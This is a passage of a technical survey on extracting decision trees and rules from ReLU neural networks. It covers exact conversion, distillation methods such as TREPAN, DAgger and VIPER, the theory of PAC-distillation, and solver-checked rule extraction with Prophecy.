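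Chang and colleagues say that the algorithm generates only "essential branches". Each branch is essential in the sense that at least one input reaches it, but not every branch affects the output. On the two-neuron network, the rules give five leaves because the first rule splits on h₂ even where h₁ is off and both sides have class B.

They call the result a soft decision tree, although each input follows a single path. The name usually refers to trees like Frosst and Hinton's, which send an input down both branches with different probabilities. Here, each node applies a sigmoid function and sends the input right if the result exceeds 0.5 and left otherwise. The sigmoid exceeds 0.5 exactly when its argument is positive, so this is an ordinary oblique test.

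Chang and colleagues also bound the size of the tree. For d inputs, hidden layers of N₁, N₂, … neurons, and K outputs, it has at most

R(N₁, d) × R(N₂, d) × … × 2^K

nodes, where R is the region count from above. They describe this as polynomial growth in the width of the hidden layers, which is correct if the number of inputs and the depth stay the same. The exponent, though, is the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers. With four inputs and three hidden layers it is 12, so doubling the width multiplies the bound by about 4,000. The bound is exponential in the number of outputs, but that factor is pessimistic for a network with many outputs and few inputs. K scores have only K(K − 1)/2 borders between pairs, so the region count limits how finely they can divide the space.

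The experiments used the simulated car and pole from the previous section. The MountainCar controller receives two inputs, the car's position and velocity, and the CartPole controller receives four. Every conversion took less than 60 seconds. The share of branches removed rose with the number of layers. The CartPole trees grew faster than the MountainCar trees, which Chang and colleagues attribute to the larger number of inputs. This is consistent with the formula, by which eight neurons can have at most 37 of 256 patterns with two inputs and at most 163 with four.

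### What the smaller tree does for verification

For MountainCar, the proof had to show that a car starting at rest at any position between −0.11 and −0.10 would reach the goal within T time steps. For CartPole, it had to show that the pole would be within 12 degrees of upright at the end.

Chang and colleagues tried two procedures. The first writes the whole run as one logical formula, with a copy of the controller for every time step, and uses a solver to check whether a failure is possible. This soon became too slow as runs got longer. For a MountainCar network with a single hidden neuron, the solver exceeded the 60,000-second limit (almost 17 hours) on runs of more than 38 steps. With the equivalent three-leaf tree, it could handle runs of up to 64 steps. For CartPole, it could not get past 10 steps with either networks or trees.

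The second procedure works in stages of one or two steps. It computes a rectangle that contains every state the system could reach at the end of a stage and starts the next stage from that rectangle. The rectangle usually also contains unreachable states, so the procedure may fail to prove a true statement, but it needs far less computation. This procedure produced the speed-ups mentioned earlier, up to 21 times for MountainCar over 200 steps and twice for CartPole over 25 steps. The speed-up grew with the number of layers in the network.

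The gain comes from how the solver represents the controller. A network needs an extra variable for each hidden neuron and several conditions to define it, while every test in a tree refers directly to the inputs. For the network with one hidden neuron in the previous section, the network's formula has five conditions and the tree's has two. But the controllers that showed this gain are small, with two or four inputs, and feasibility checks remove many of their trees' branches. A network with dozens of inputs could produce a tree too large for any such gain.

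### Using limits on the inputs

The region counts above cover inputs of any size, but real inputs usually have limits. A conversion can add these limits to every feasibility check to remove branches that only impossible inputs would reach. In the two-neuron network, if x₂ could never exceed 1/2, every class A leaf would be empty and the tree would shrink to a single leaf.

Logemann and Veith remove unreachable branches in NN2EQCDT, an algorithm they first published in 2023. It processes the network layer by layer. Before adding a node, it checks whether the node's test is compatible with all the tests above it and with the limits on the inputs. For a version of MountainCar with continuous actions, these limits were −1.2 to 0.6 for the position and −0.07 to 0.07 for the velocity. The 2023 version used general-purpose logic solvers for these checks, and the later version uses linear programs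 because they are more efficient. At the end, the algorithm removes tests that have the same result for every input that reaches them.

They also converted a controller for a simulated power grid. It reads the voltages at ten points in the grid and sets the active and reactive power of a solar installation. Only two regions remained, and almost all the simulated data fell into one of them. For nearly all of the simulation, the controller therefore computed two weighted sums, one for each output, followed by a tanh function and a cap that the tree doesn't include. Ten inputs could have produced far more regions. The number that remain depends on where the trained network's borders lie, and a network can have many neurons that never switch within the range of inputs that matters.

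A tree built this way is exactly equivalent to the network only within the input limits. This does no harm when the limits are physical or the simulator enforces them, but it matters more when they come from data. Logemann and Veith report that restricting the inputs to the box spanned by the simulated points gives an interpretable result in their power-grid experiment. If a grid disturbance pushed a voltage outside such a box, the tree would no longer be guaranteed to match the network. Checking the limits at run time takes only two comparisons per input.

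### Keeping only the patterns in a dataset

RENTT, the algorithm by Monke and colleagues, builds branches only for the activation patterns that occur in a dataset and makes no feasibility checks. It works layer by layer, adding a node with its effective weights for each distinct pattern across the layers processed so far. The software handles only fully connected networks.

The number of leaves can't exceed the number of examples, however large the network is. The Iris dataset has 150 flowers, so its tree has at most 150 leaves. RENTT therefore remains usable when the network has many inputs, where feasibility checks may remove almost no branches.

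Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with ECDT, the exact conversion by Nguyen and colleagues, on Iris and two other small classification datasets. They trained ten networks of each size and fitted curves of the form y = a·x^b, where x is the number of hidden neurons:

| | RENTT | ECDT |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted exponent b for runtime | 1.3 to 1.5 | 18.9 to 19.0 |
| Fitted exponent b for memory | 1.7 to 1.9 | 8.6 to 8.7 |
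| Extrapolated runtime at 10,000 neurons | 3 to 30 minutes | about 10^57 seconds |
| Extrapolated memory at 10,000 neurons | 31 to 630 GB | about 10^23 GB |

The exponents come from fits to measurements on the larger networks each program could handle. The figures for 10,000 neurons are extrapolations, which Monke and colleagues introduce with the words "if hardware constraints were no limitations". Later in the paper they write that networks of this size "require 31-630 GB of RAM", as if they had measured it, though their computer had 96 GB.

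The extrapolation of ECDT's runtime is unreliable. Monke and colleagues say the runtime grows exponentially, but they fit a power law, which grows much more slowly in the long run. On their logarithmic plot, a quantity that doubles with each neuron has a slope of about 0.69 times the number of neurons, which reaches 19 at about 27 neurons and keeps rising. An unpruned tree for 10,000 neurons would have about 10^3010 leaves, so the extrapolated 10^57 seconds is a vast underestimate, though even that runtime is infeasible.

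The compared methods also have different guarantees, since ECDT aims to match the network on every input and RENTT only on patterns that occurred in the data. Much of RENTT's advantage comes from leaving out branches that an exact tree would need. A comparison with Chang and colleagues' algorithm or NN2EQCDT would show more clearly what the weaker guarantee saves. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that removing only impossible patterns would keep the tree exact for unseen inputs, but would require significantly more memory and runtime.

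### When a new pattern arrives

A RENTT tree has no formula for patterns that were missing from its data. How much this matters depends on how often new inputs produce such patterns.

Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, provide useful evidence, although they don't build trees. They trained ReLU classifiers on five datasets, using 80% of each for training and 20% for testing, and counted the patterns in both parts. With three hidden layers of 16, 8 and 4 neurons, they found:

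| Dataset | Inputs | Patterns in training | Patterns in test | Test patterns not seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 35 | 11 | 2 |
| Wheat seeds | 7 | 52 | 25 | 8 |
| Phone motion sensors | 6 | 1,226 | 722 | 86 |
| Diabetes survey | 16 | 1,456 | 1,035 | 77 |
| Spam e-mail | 57 | 1,981 | 507 | 235 |

The spam classifier is the worst case, since almost half of the patterns in its test set had not appeared in training. Each new pattern came from at least one of the about 920 test e-mails, so a tree built from the training patterns would have had no branch for at least a quarter of those e-mails. The network had only 28 hidden neurons, but about 3,700 training e-mails produced 1,981 patterns. With fewer than two e-mails per pattern, it isn't surprising that further e-mails kept producing new ones.

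More data and smaller networks both help reduce the number of inputs left without a branch. The diabetes survey has more than 250,000 entries, so its 77 new patterns could account for as little as 0.15% of the test set. With a single hidden layer of eight neurons, the spam classifier had 139 test patterns, six of them new. The count of new patterns doesn't show how many inputs are affected, so anyone building such a tree should measure the share of held-out inputs that have no branch.

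The held-out inputs must not have contributed any patterns to the tree. Monke and colleagues pruned their tree using the patterns in both the training and the test data. A perfect match on that test data confirms that the formulas and the code are right, but it isn't evidence of how the tree handles new patterns, because the tree was built to have a branch for every test example.

As in the thermometer example, software that has dropped the tests with only one observed outcome can send such inputs to a wrong leaf without warning. If it has kept those tests, it can detect the new pattern, compute the missing formula from the network's weights and add the branch. Monke and colleagues point out that the original network must then stay in memory, so the tree no longer replaces it. Falling back on the network is at least safe, and the network can compute the output for such an input directly.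 The software could instead refuse to answer, which is reasonable for the diabetes survey but hardly for a spam filter that would have to refuse a quarter of all e-mails.

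## Training a small tree to imitate the network

Trees that follow a network's activation patterns can need thousands of leaves, even when they cover only the patterns that occur in a dataset. Getting a tree with twenty leaves requires fixing the size first and accepting that the tree will sometimes disagree with the network. The usual approach is to run many inputs through the network, record its outputs, and train an ordinary decision tree on those outputs instead of the true labels. Researchers call this distillation or, in older work, model compression.

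### The procedure

Distillation takes four steps:

1. Choose a distribution of inputs. The training data are the obvious source, but the network can label any input, so one can add unlabelled data or generate artificial examples.
2. Run the inputs through the network and record its outputs, either the predicted classes or the probabilities behind them.
3. Fit a tree to these outputs under a limit on its depth or its number of leaves. Standard learners such as CART and C4.5 choose the test that best separates the classes at the root, then do the same on each side.
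4. Draw fresh inputs from the same distribution and measure how often the tree and the network agree on them.

Limiting the tree's size can reduce its fidelity to the network. For example, the two-neuron network from the earlier sections predicts class A exactly when x₂ > 1/2 and x₁ + x₂ > 1. If the inputs are uniform on the unit square and the tree may use only one axis-aligned test, the best choice is x₂ > 1/2, with class A above the line and class B below it. This tree disagrees with the network only where x₂ > 1/2 but x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. That region is a triangle of area 1/8, so the fidelity is 87.5%.

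Further tests approximate the diagonal border with a staircase. If the tree assigns class A only when x₂ > 1/2 and x₁ > 1/4, the disagreement falls to 1/16. A staircase of n evenly spaced tests disagrees with the network on 1/(8n) of the square, so 99% fidelity takes 13 tests and 99.9% takes 125. As with the thermometers, no finite staircase matches the network exactly.

The result also depends on the first step. If x₁ never exceeded 1/2 and the inputs were uniform on that half of the square, a quarter of them would fall in the triangle, so the single test x₂ > 1/2 would have a fidelity of only 3/4.

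### Early methods for classifiers

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN to overcome a weakness of ordinary tree learners. Each split divides the data, so the learner has few examples left when it chooses the lower tests. In one of their datasets, which has 303 heart patients, three even splits leave fewer than 40 patients at each node. Because a network can label any number of new inputs, TREPAN generates extra inputs that satisfy every test on the path to a node, until it has at least 1,000 examples for choosing the next test.

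To generate an input, TREPAN draws each feature separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the tests on the path. This keeps the individual values realistic but can produce combinations that never occur, such as a young patient with an old patient's lab results. The tree may then use some of its few tests to imitate the network on such inputs.

At each step, TREPAN expands the node with the largest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node. A node that receives 30% of the inputs and has a fidelity of 90% scores 0.03, so TREPAN expands it before one that receives 5% and has a fidelity of 60%, which scores 0.02. A test can take the form "at least m of these n conditions hold". A node becomes a leaf when it almost certainly contains a single class, and growth stops once the tree has a set number of tests, which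 was 15 in the experiments.

Craven and Shavlik applied TREPAN to networks with at most 40 hidden neurons and compared its trees with those that C4.5 learned from the true labels:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
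| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate on all four tasks, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. On protein-coding DNA they averaged 10 tests, compared with 155 for C4.5. But the promoter tree agreed with the true labels more often than with the network, so it was a good classifier but a less reliable guide to what the network does.

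In the soft tree that Frosst and Hinton used in 2017, the probability of going right at node i is

p_i(x) = σ(β(w_i·x + b_i)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The weights w_i and the constant b_i define an oblique test, and a larger β makes the choice of branch closer to all-or-nothing. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. Each leaf gives every class a probability that does not depend on the input. All these quantities change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can adjust the whole tree at once, whereas CART chooses one test at a time.

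For each training image, Frosst and Hinton combined the true label with the network's predicted probabilities to get a target distribution T. These probabilities carry more information than a class label. If the network gives an image of a 3 a small probability of being an 8, for example, the tree can learn that the image lies near the border between those classes. The training loss is the cross-entropy between T and each leaf's distribution Q, weighted by the probability P of reaching the leaf:

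L(x) = −Σ_leaves P(x) Σ_k T_k log Q_k.

The formula in the paper has an extra logarithm around the sum, which must be a misprint because the sum is negative and has no logarithm. Training also needed a penalty for nodes that sent nearly all inputs to one side. Without it, the tree got stuck with many branches unused.

On MNIST, a soft tree of depth 8 reached at most 94.45% accuracy when trained on the true labels alone. Distillation raised this to 96.76%, about halfway to the network's own accuracy. It closed less of the gap on a dataset of capital letters, where the tree improved from 78.0% to 81.0% but the networks it imitated reached 95.9%.

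The MNIST tree is eight tests deep, but it has 255 tests with 784 pixel weights each, or about 200,000 weights in all. A single prediction uses only the eight tests on the path to the most probable leaf. Averaging over all the leaves is slightly more accurate, but then every test contributes to the prediction.

### Early methods for controllers

Each decision a controller makes affects the inputs it receives later. If a tree learns only from states that the network visited, a single mistake can take it to a state unlike any in its training data, where it is likely to make more mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an earlier result that an imitator that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of 0.1% and 200 steps, that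 is up to 40 mistakes, compared with an expected 0.2 if mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. With a network as the expert and a tree as the imitator, it works as follows:

1. Run the network, record the states and its actions, and train a first tree on them.
2. Run the tree and record the states it visits.
3. Compute which action the network would take in each of those states, and add these pairs to the dataset.
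4. Train a new tree on the whole dataset, and repeat from step 2.
5. Keep the tree that performs best in validation.

The textbook-style *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) likewise explains that the training data gradually come to match the states that the learner itself produces. Ross and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the extra loss from imitation is at most about uTε, where ε is now the error on the collected data and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss. When an expert can quickly recover from a mistake, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T, but if one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T and the bound is no better than before.

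*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) addresses such serious mistakes with VIPER, a version of DAgger for decision trees. Its example is a corridor with a large reward behind a side door near the left end and a slightly smaller reward at the right end. A policy that always goes left matches the expert in every state it visits except at the door, so a learner that only counts disagreements would prefer it to a policy that always goes right, which disagrees with the expert almost everywhere. But always going left misses the door and gets no reward, while always going right gets nearly the maximum.

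VIPER therefore gives each state s the weight

V(s) − min_a Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from s and Q(s, a) is the total if it first takes action a. The weight is large when the worst action would be very costly. In each round, VIPER samples states from the dataset in proportion to their weights and trains a tree on the sample with CART. DAgger's guarantee requires a convex loss function, which decision trees don't have, so Bastani and colleagues describe this step as a heuristic.

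The weighting made the trees much smaller. On the video game Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score and DAgger needed 7,967. For a cart that had to balance a pole while moving to the right, a tree with a single test was enough. On the harder task of controlling a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and earned 96% of the network's reward. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) confirms that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's, but finds that they don't offer the best trade-off between size and performance.

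Bastani and colleagues wanted trees because they are easier to verify than networks. A 31-node tree for a simplified Pong played perfectly in 50 test runs, but a solver then found that it could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network didn't fail in this case, so the fault came from the imitation. Adding one node at the top of the tree fixed the problem, and the solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses.

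In *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2020), Meng, Wang and colleagues applied the same method to systems that manage internet traffic, including one that chooses the quality of streamed video. They added a final pruning step to make the trees small enough for engineers to read. The trees performed within 2% of the original networks and made decisions up to 27 times faster.

### Two studies from 2026

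In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network to prevent overloads in a simulated power grid with 14 substations. The network can take 219 actions, most of which change how equipment connects within a substation. The researchers ran the network and kept only states in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit. For each of these states, they sampled three actions from the network's probabilities and used them as labels to train a tree with at most 100 leaves.

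The resulting tree has a depth of 18 and 100 leaves. It chose the network's most probable action in 78.3% of the test states and one of its three most probable actions in 99.9%. These figures were easier to reach because the network relied heavily on two actions. One leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always chooses the same action. If that leaf covers a similar share of the test states, the other leaves can account for at most 10.4 percentage points of the 78.3% agreement, so the network must prefer that leaf's action in at least about 68% of the test states. A single-leaf tree that always chose this action would then agree with the network that often.

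The tree nevertheless controlled the grid better than the network. In 100 simulations of up to three weeks, it kept the grid running to the end 59 times, compared with 37 times for the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest several reasons. The network had not finished learning and chose its actions partly at random, whereas the tree always takes the same action in a given state. The tree also learned only from stressed states, where the choice of action matters most. Making the network always take its most probable action would show how much of the improvement comes from removing the randomness.

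A random forest trained on the same data matched the network's top action in only 63.3% of the test states but performed as well as the tree, so fidelity was a poor predictor of performance in this study. The network relies mainly on how heavily the lines are loaded, while the tree mostly tests how the equipment is connected. Reading the tree therefore shows how the tree controls the grid, but it would give a misleading account of how the network chooses actions. In one simulation, the tree also briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit.

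In *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification*, Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub (2026) chose a task with a known mathematical answer, counting a polynomial's real roots from its coefficients. A quadratic ax² + bx + c has real roots when b² ≥ 4ac. Trees given the ratio b²/(ac) as a feature learned a threshold near 4 and classified every quadratic correctly. For cubics, trees given a similar ratio learned a threshold of 3.999; the exact value is 4. Trees reached 99.4% accuracy on quartics with the help of several classical formulas.

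Quintics, polynomials of degree five, were much harder. They have one, three or five real roots, and Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub averaged the accuracy over these three classes, so guessing scores 33%. Networks scored 84.3% from the raw coefficients, and trees only 59.9%. The trees learned from the true labels rather than imitating a network. Their score rose to 84.2% with one additional feature, which counts how often the polynomial's sign changes from one critical point (a point where its slope is zero) to the next.

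The distillation experiment used a network trained on 63 hand-made features, including the sign-change count, and a tree trained to imitate that network. The tree had a fidelity of 98.9% and scored 84.6%, compared with 87.0% for the network. Trees trained on the true labels with all 63 features scored only 68.2%, so imitating the network helped a lot. The extracted rule predicts one real root if there are no sign changes, three if there is one, and five if there are two or more.

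Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub say that the rule has a clear mathematical foundation, but it isn't correct for all quintics. For example, x(x² − 1)((x − 1.5)² + 0.01) has two sign changes between its critical points and only three real roots, −1, 0 and 1. A quintic with five distinct real roots always has three sign changes. Because the tree agrees with the network so often, the network must make many of the same mistakes. High fidelity and a simple rule are therefore not evidence that the network has learned the correct mathematics.

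The poor results on quintics may also be weaker evidence against trees than they seem. The 63 features included sign counts from Sturm sequences, a classical method for counting real roots. The difference between two of these counts is the number of distinct real roots, so a small tree could use them to classify every such quintic correctly. Trees with these features scored only 62.1%, which suggests a problem in how the software computed the features or trained the trees. The results show more clearly that a small axis-aligned tree depends on someone supplying features in which the rule is simple.

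### When a small tree can be found

Some functions have no small tree. One example is the parity of n binary inputs, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Changing any input changes the answer, so every path must test all n inputs and the tree needs 2^n leaves. A ReLU network can compute parity with one hidden layer of n neurons. For 20 inputs, an exact tree has more than a million leaves. Under uniform inputs, a tree with 1,000 leaves has a fidelity of at most 50.05%, regardless of how it is trained or how many queries are used.

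Even if a small tree exists, finding it may take too long. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, studies this problem with a definition called PAC-distillation, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Let F be a class of source models, such as certain networks, and G a class of target models, such as trees of a given size. The algorithm receives a model f from F, including its weights, and a number of inputs drawn from an unknown distribution D. It has to return a model g from G such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

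P(g(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε for x drawn from D.

In other words, g must have a fidelity of at least 1 − ε. The algorithm must achieve this for every f in F and every D, within stated limits on its running time and number of samples.

In the older theory of PAC learning, the algorithm receives only the inputs and their labels. Distillation can't be harder than this, because an algorithm that has the model can compute the labels itself. It can be far easier. For example, suppose a function depends on only k of d binary features. Computer scientists conjecture that learning it from noisy examples takes on the order of d^k steps, which is ten billion for d = 100 and k = 5. If a trained network already computes the function, the number of queries needed to extract it grows only like k log d + 2^k, which is less than a hundred for these values, ignoring constant factors.

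Queries are less effective for general decision trees. For arbitrary input distributions, finding a small tree remains NP-hard with queries alone. For uniform inputs, the best known query-only algorithm runs in nearly polynomial time. Boix-Adserà obtains a polynomial-time algorithm by also reading the network's internal activations.

This requires an assumption about those activations. Let φ(x) be the list of all the hidden neurons' outputs for input x. Suppose that the network computes the same function as some small tree, even though nothing in its weights shows this directly. Each path that starts at the tree's root corresponds to an AND of conditions, such as "x₃ is true and x₇ is false". The linear representation property requires that, for every such AND, there is a weight vector w with

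w·φ(x) = 1 if all the conditions hold, and 0 otherwise,

for all inputs x. The length of w must also stay below a bound τ. In effect, the network must have computed every intermediate step of the tree in a form that a weighted sum of its neurons can recover.

The algorithm uses this property to search for the tree's paths before it builds the tree:

1. Start with the empty AND, which corresponds to the root and is true for every input.
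2. For each candidate AND, train a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations φ(x), to predict whether the AND is true. Discard the candidate if no probe within the bound τ predicts it accurately.
3. Extend each remaining AND by one further condition in every possible way, and repeat step 2 up to a chosen depth.
4. For each AND found, estimate from samples how the network's outputs are distributed among the inputs that satisfy it.
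5. Use dynamic programming, which builds the best large tree from the best smaller ones, to find the tree of the permitted size that agrees with the network most often.

Boix-Adserà proves that weight vectors below the bound can represent only a limited number of different ANDs of a given length. This limit doesn't depend on how many ANDs are possible, so the search keeps a manageable list at each depth. Without the limit, the list could grow so long that steps 2 and 3 would be too slow.

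The main theorem applies to binary inputs and to networks that compute a tree with s nodes and depth r and have the linear representation property. For uniformly distributed inputs, the running time is polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of neurons, s, 1/ε, log(1/δ), τ and the largest length of φ(x). For other distributions, it is also polynomial in 2^r, so it is exponential in the depth. The uniform case is easier because each further test halves the share of inputs that stay on a path, so almost no inputs reach very deep branches and the algorithm can ignore them.

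For shallow trees, the high fidelity that the theorem guarantees can imply exact equivalence. If two trees of depth r disagree on some binary input, they disagree on every input that reaches the same pair of leaves. Reaching both leaves takes at most 2r conditions, so these inputs make up at least 1/4^r of all possible inputs, or about 0.1% for depth 5. Two depth-5 trees that disagree on a smaller share of uniformly distributed inputs must therefore give the same output on every input. The argument only works if the network computes a tree of that depth.

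Boix-Adserà tested whether trained networks have the required property, using random trees with 100 binary inputs and depths from 2 to 5. Five networks for each depth learned the trees from 100,000 labelled examples, or a million for depth 5. The extraction algorithm kept only the k ANDs that the probes predicted best at each level. For depth 4 and k = 200, it recovered all five trees to within rounding, using probes for only 0.15% of the possible ANDs.

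For depth 5, the extracted trees agreed with the true trees on 69% to 81% of inputs with k = 10. With k = 1,000, four of the five trees agreed on 100% of inputs after rounding, and the fifth agreed on 97%. This took about 540,000 of the nearly 2.5 billion possible probes per tree. The experiment supports the assumption for networks that learned from data generated by small trees. It doesn't show whether networks trained on ordinary data compute anything close to a small tree, and Boix-Adserà leaves tests beyond artificial data to future work. With binary inputs, one can run the algorithm and measure the extracted tree's fidelity, but a low score could mean either that no small tree exists or that the network lacks the linear representation property.

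The theorem doesn't cover continuous inputs, where thresholds create a further difficulty. In *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, Kumar (2026) studies how well ReLU networks with one hidden layer can approximate an axis-aligned tree whose output is 0 or 1. Kumar measures a function's complexity by its Radon total variation, which reflects how large the weights of such a network must be to represent it, however many neurons it has. For functions of one variable, this is essentially the total change in slope. A ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a distance w has a slope of 1/w, so its slope changes by 2/w in total. As w approaches zero, the ramp approaches a sudden jump and the total change grows without limit.

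Kumar proves that a tree's 0-or-1 output has infinite Radon total variation for any number of inputs. A network with one hidden layer and a fixed limit on its weights therefore cannot approximate that output to arbitrary accuracy. Matching the tree's classes is easier, because the network's score only has to be on the correct side of a cutoff. For a tree that assigns one class to a single box, Kumar constructs a smooth score with finite Radon total variation that equals 1 inside the box and is less than 1 outside it, so a cutoff at 1 recovers the box exactly.

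Binary inputs avoid the problem because no input lies close to a threshold. If each condition is 1 when true and 0 when false, a single ReLU neuron computes the AND of k conditions exactly, as max(0, their sum − k + 1).

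## Extracting rules over hidden neurons for one output property

A tree that imitates a whole network must give an answer for every input, including those on which no small tree is accurate. Someone who only wants to know when the network outputs a 2, or when it is likely to be wrong, can keep the branches that reliably lead to that result and discard the rest. Prophecy, a tool built by Gopinath and colleagues, does this with a tree that tests hidden neurons instead of input features.

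### From activations to rules

The procedure has eight steps:

1. Choose an output property, such as "the predicted class is 2", and a layer of the network, usually a fully connected layer near the output.
2. Run a dataset through the network and record that layer's activations for each input, either as numbers or as on/off states.
3. Label each input by whether the output has the property.
4. Train a decision tree to predict the labels from the activations.
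5. Keep only the paths to pure leaves, where all the training examples have the same label.
6. Rank the resulting rules by support.
7. Test the rules on held-out data. Precision is the share of the inputs meeting a rule's precondition that have the property, and recall is the rule's coverage on that dataset.
8. Try to prove the rule with the most support, and shrink the region it covers if the proof fails.

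When the property is a predicted class, Prophecy uses the class itself as the label, so one tree provides rules for every class.

Step 4 uses an ordinary tree learner from the scikit-learn library, much as distillation does. A distilled tree must keep its impure leaves because it has to give an output for every input, but Prophecy can discard them, and each remaining rule can be used on its own. The conditions in these rules also differ from those in a distilled tree. They refer to features the network has learned, such as "neuron 12 is off", so checking them for an input requires running the network up to the layer containing those neurons.

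For the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, with on/off activations and inputs drawn uniformly from the unit square, the tree tests h₁ and, if h₁ is on, h₂. Only the leaf where both neurons are on contains both classes, so Prophecy discards it.

The rule "h₁ on and h₂ off implies A" is true for every input, because the score then equals h₁. It covers an area of 1/4, which is 2/3 of class A's total area of 3/8. The rule "h₁ off implies B" covers half the square and 4/5 of class B.

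Covering more of class A requires rules that use the neurons' values. For example, "h₁ > 1/3 and h₂ ≤ 1/3" also guarantees a positive score. Adding this rule to the first raises the coverage from 2/3 to 8/9. More thresholds bring the coverage closer to 1, but no finite number of them reaches it, because the border between the classes, h₁ = h₂, is a diagonal line in the plane of h₁ and h₂.

### The inputs that a layer pattern covers

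Write F(x) for the network's output and F_l(x) for the activations at layer l. A Prophecy rule has the form

for every input x, σ(F_l(x)) ⇒ P(F(x)),

where P is the output property and the pattern σ is an AND of conditions. Each condition compares one neuron with a threshold, and on/off states are the special case where the threshold is zero.

σ describes a box in the space of the layer's activations, possibly with some sides missing, so it is convex there, but the set of inputs that satisfy σ usually isn't. For each activation pattern of the earlier layers, the conditions in σ become linear inequalities in x, and the inputs that satisfy σ with that pattern form one convex region. The rule covers the union of these regions. With k earlier neurons there can be up to 2^k regions, although many may be empty.

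Adding one neuron, C = max(0, A + B − 2), to the thermometer network illustrates this. C is on exactly when the alarm sounds. If A is on and B is off, C is on when x₁ − x₂ > 3. If B is on and A is off, C is on when x₂ − x₁ > 3. No input turns C on under the other two combinations of A and B. The single condition "C is on" therefore covers both separate regions in the alarm's preimage.

But "C is on" only restates that the alarm sounds. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues introduced the method behind Prophecy in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), where they warn that rules from a layer too close to the output can be uninteresting for this reason.

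They distinguish *layer properties*, which constrain neurons in one layer, from *input properties*. An input property that constrains a neuron must also constrain every neuron that feeds into it, so the property always describes a single convex region of inputs. Such regions are easier to describe but often tiny. In an aircraft network discussed below, one pattern at the fifth layer had a support of 109,417 inputs. The researchers extracted 3,600 input properties from it, but these covered only 5,532 of those inputs, or about 1.5 each.

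### Relaxing the pattern of one input

To find an input property, the 2019 method starts from a single input whose output has the desired property and relaxes its activation pattern:

1. Fix every hidden neuron in the state it has for this input, and ask a solver whether the property holds throughout that linear region. If it doesn't, add the property itself as a condition and stop.
2. Free all the neurons in the last hidden layer and ask the solver again. If the property still holds, continue with the layer before it.
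3. When freeing a layer breaks the rule, restore that layer and try to free its neurons one at a time. Keep only the conditions that the rule needs.

In the two-neuron network, the input (0.2, 0.3) leaves both neurons off and has class B. Freeing both neurons would admit every input, including those of class A. Freeing only h₁ leaves the condition "h₂ off", which also admits some inputs of class A. Freeing only h₂ leaves "h₁ off", which still guarantees class B and increases the region's area from 1/4 to 1/2. For the class A input (0.2, 0.9), neither neuron can be freed, so the result is again "h₁ on and h₂ off".

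The order in which the algorithm tries to free neurons within a layer can change the rule, although Gopinath and colleagues write that it doesn't matter. Any order produces a rule without superfluous conditions, but not always the same rule. For example, if a score is the sum of two neurons that are both on, either one is enough to make it positive, and the rule keeps whichever neuron the algorithm tries to free last.

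The regions also vary greatly in size. On a handwritten-digit network with ten layers of ten neurons, the method found 22 input properties, with supports from 1 to 3,904 of the 60,000 training images. Every relaxation step needs a solver call, which is slow for larger networks. Learning a tree from activations avoids these repeated calls, because the solver only has to check the finished rule.

### Proving a rule with a solver

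Prophecy uses Marabou, a solver that represents a network as linear equations plus a condition for each ReLU. For a rule that implies class c, it asks about each other class c′ in turn: does any input that meets the precondition give c′ a higher score than c? If the answer is no for every c′, the rule is proved, and if Marabou finds such an input, it is a counterexample. (The printed pseudocode has this inequality the wrong way round, so it would search for inputs that agree with the rule.)

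These checks can be slow. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) shows that most versions of the problem are co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Prophecy can work with solvers other than Marabou, and there are strong alternatives. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 competing tools, with α,β-CROWN in first place. Marabou is not among them.

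Prophecy proves a narrower rule than the one it learned. It takes the training examples that support the rule and finds the smallest and largest value of every input feature and of every neuron in the layer. It first tries to prove the rule only for inputs within all of these ranges. Gopinath and colleagues call the ranges "over-approximation boxes", and the boxes contain every supporting example. But all activations within the layer's ranges also satisfy the rule's precondition, so the boxes under-approximate the set of inputs the rule covers. For example, if no supporting image has ink in a certain corner pixel, the proof doesn't cover any image that does.

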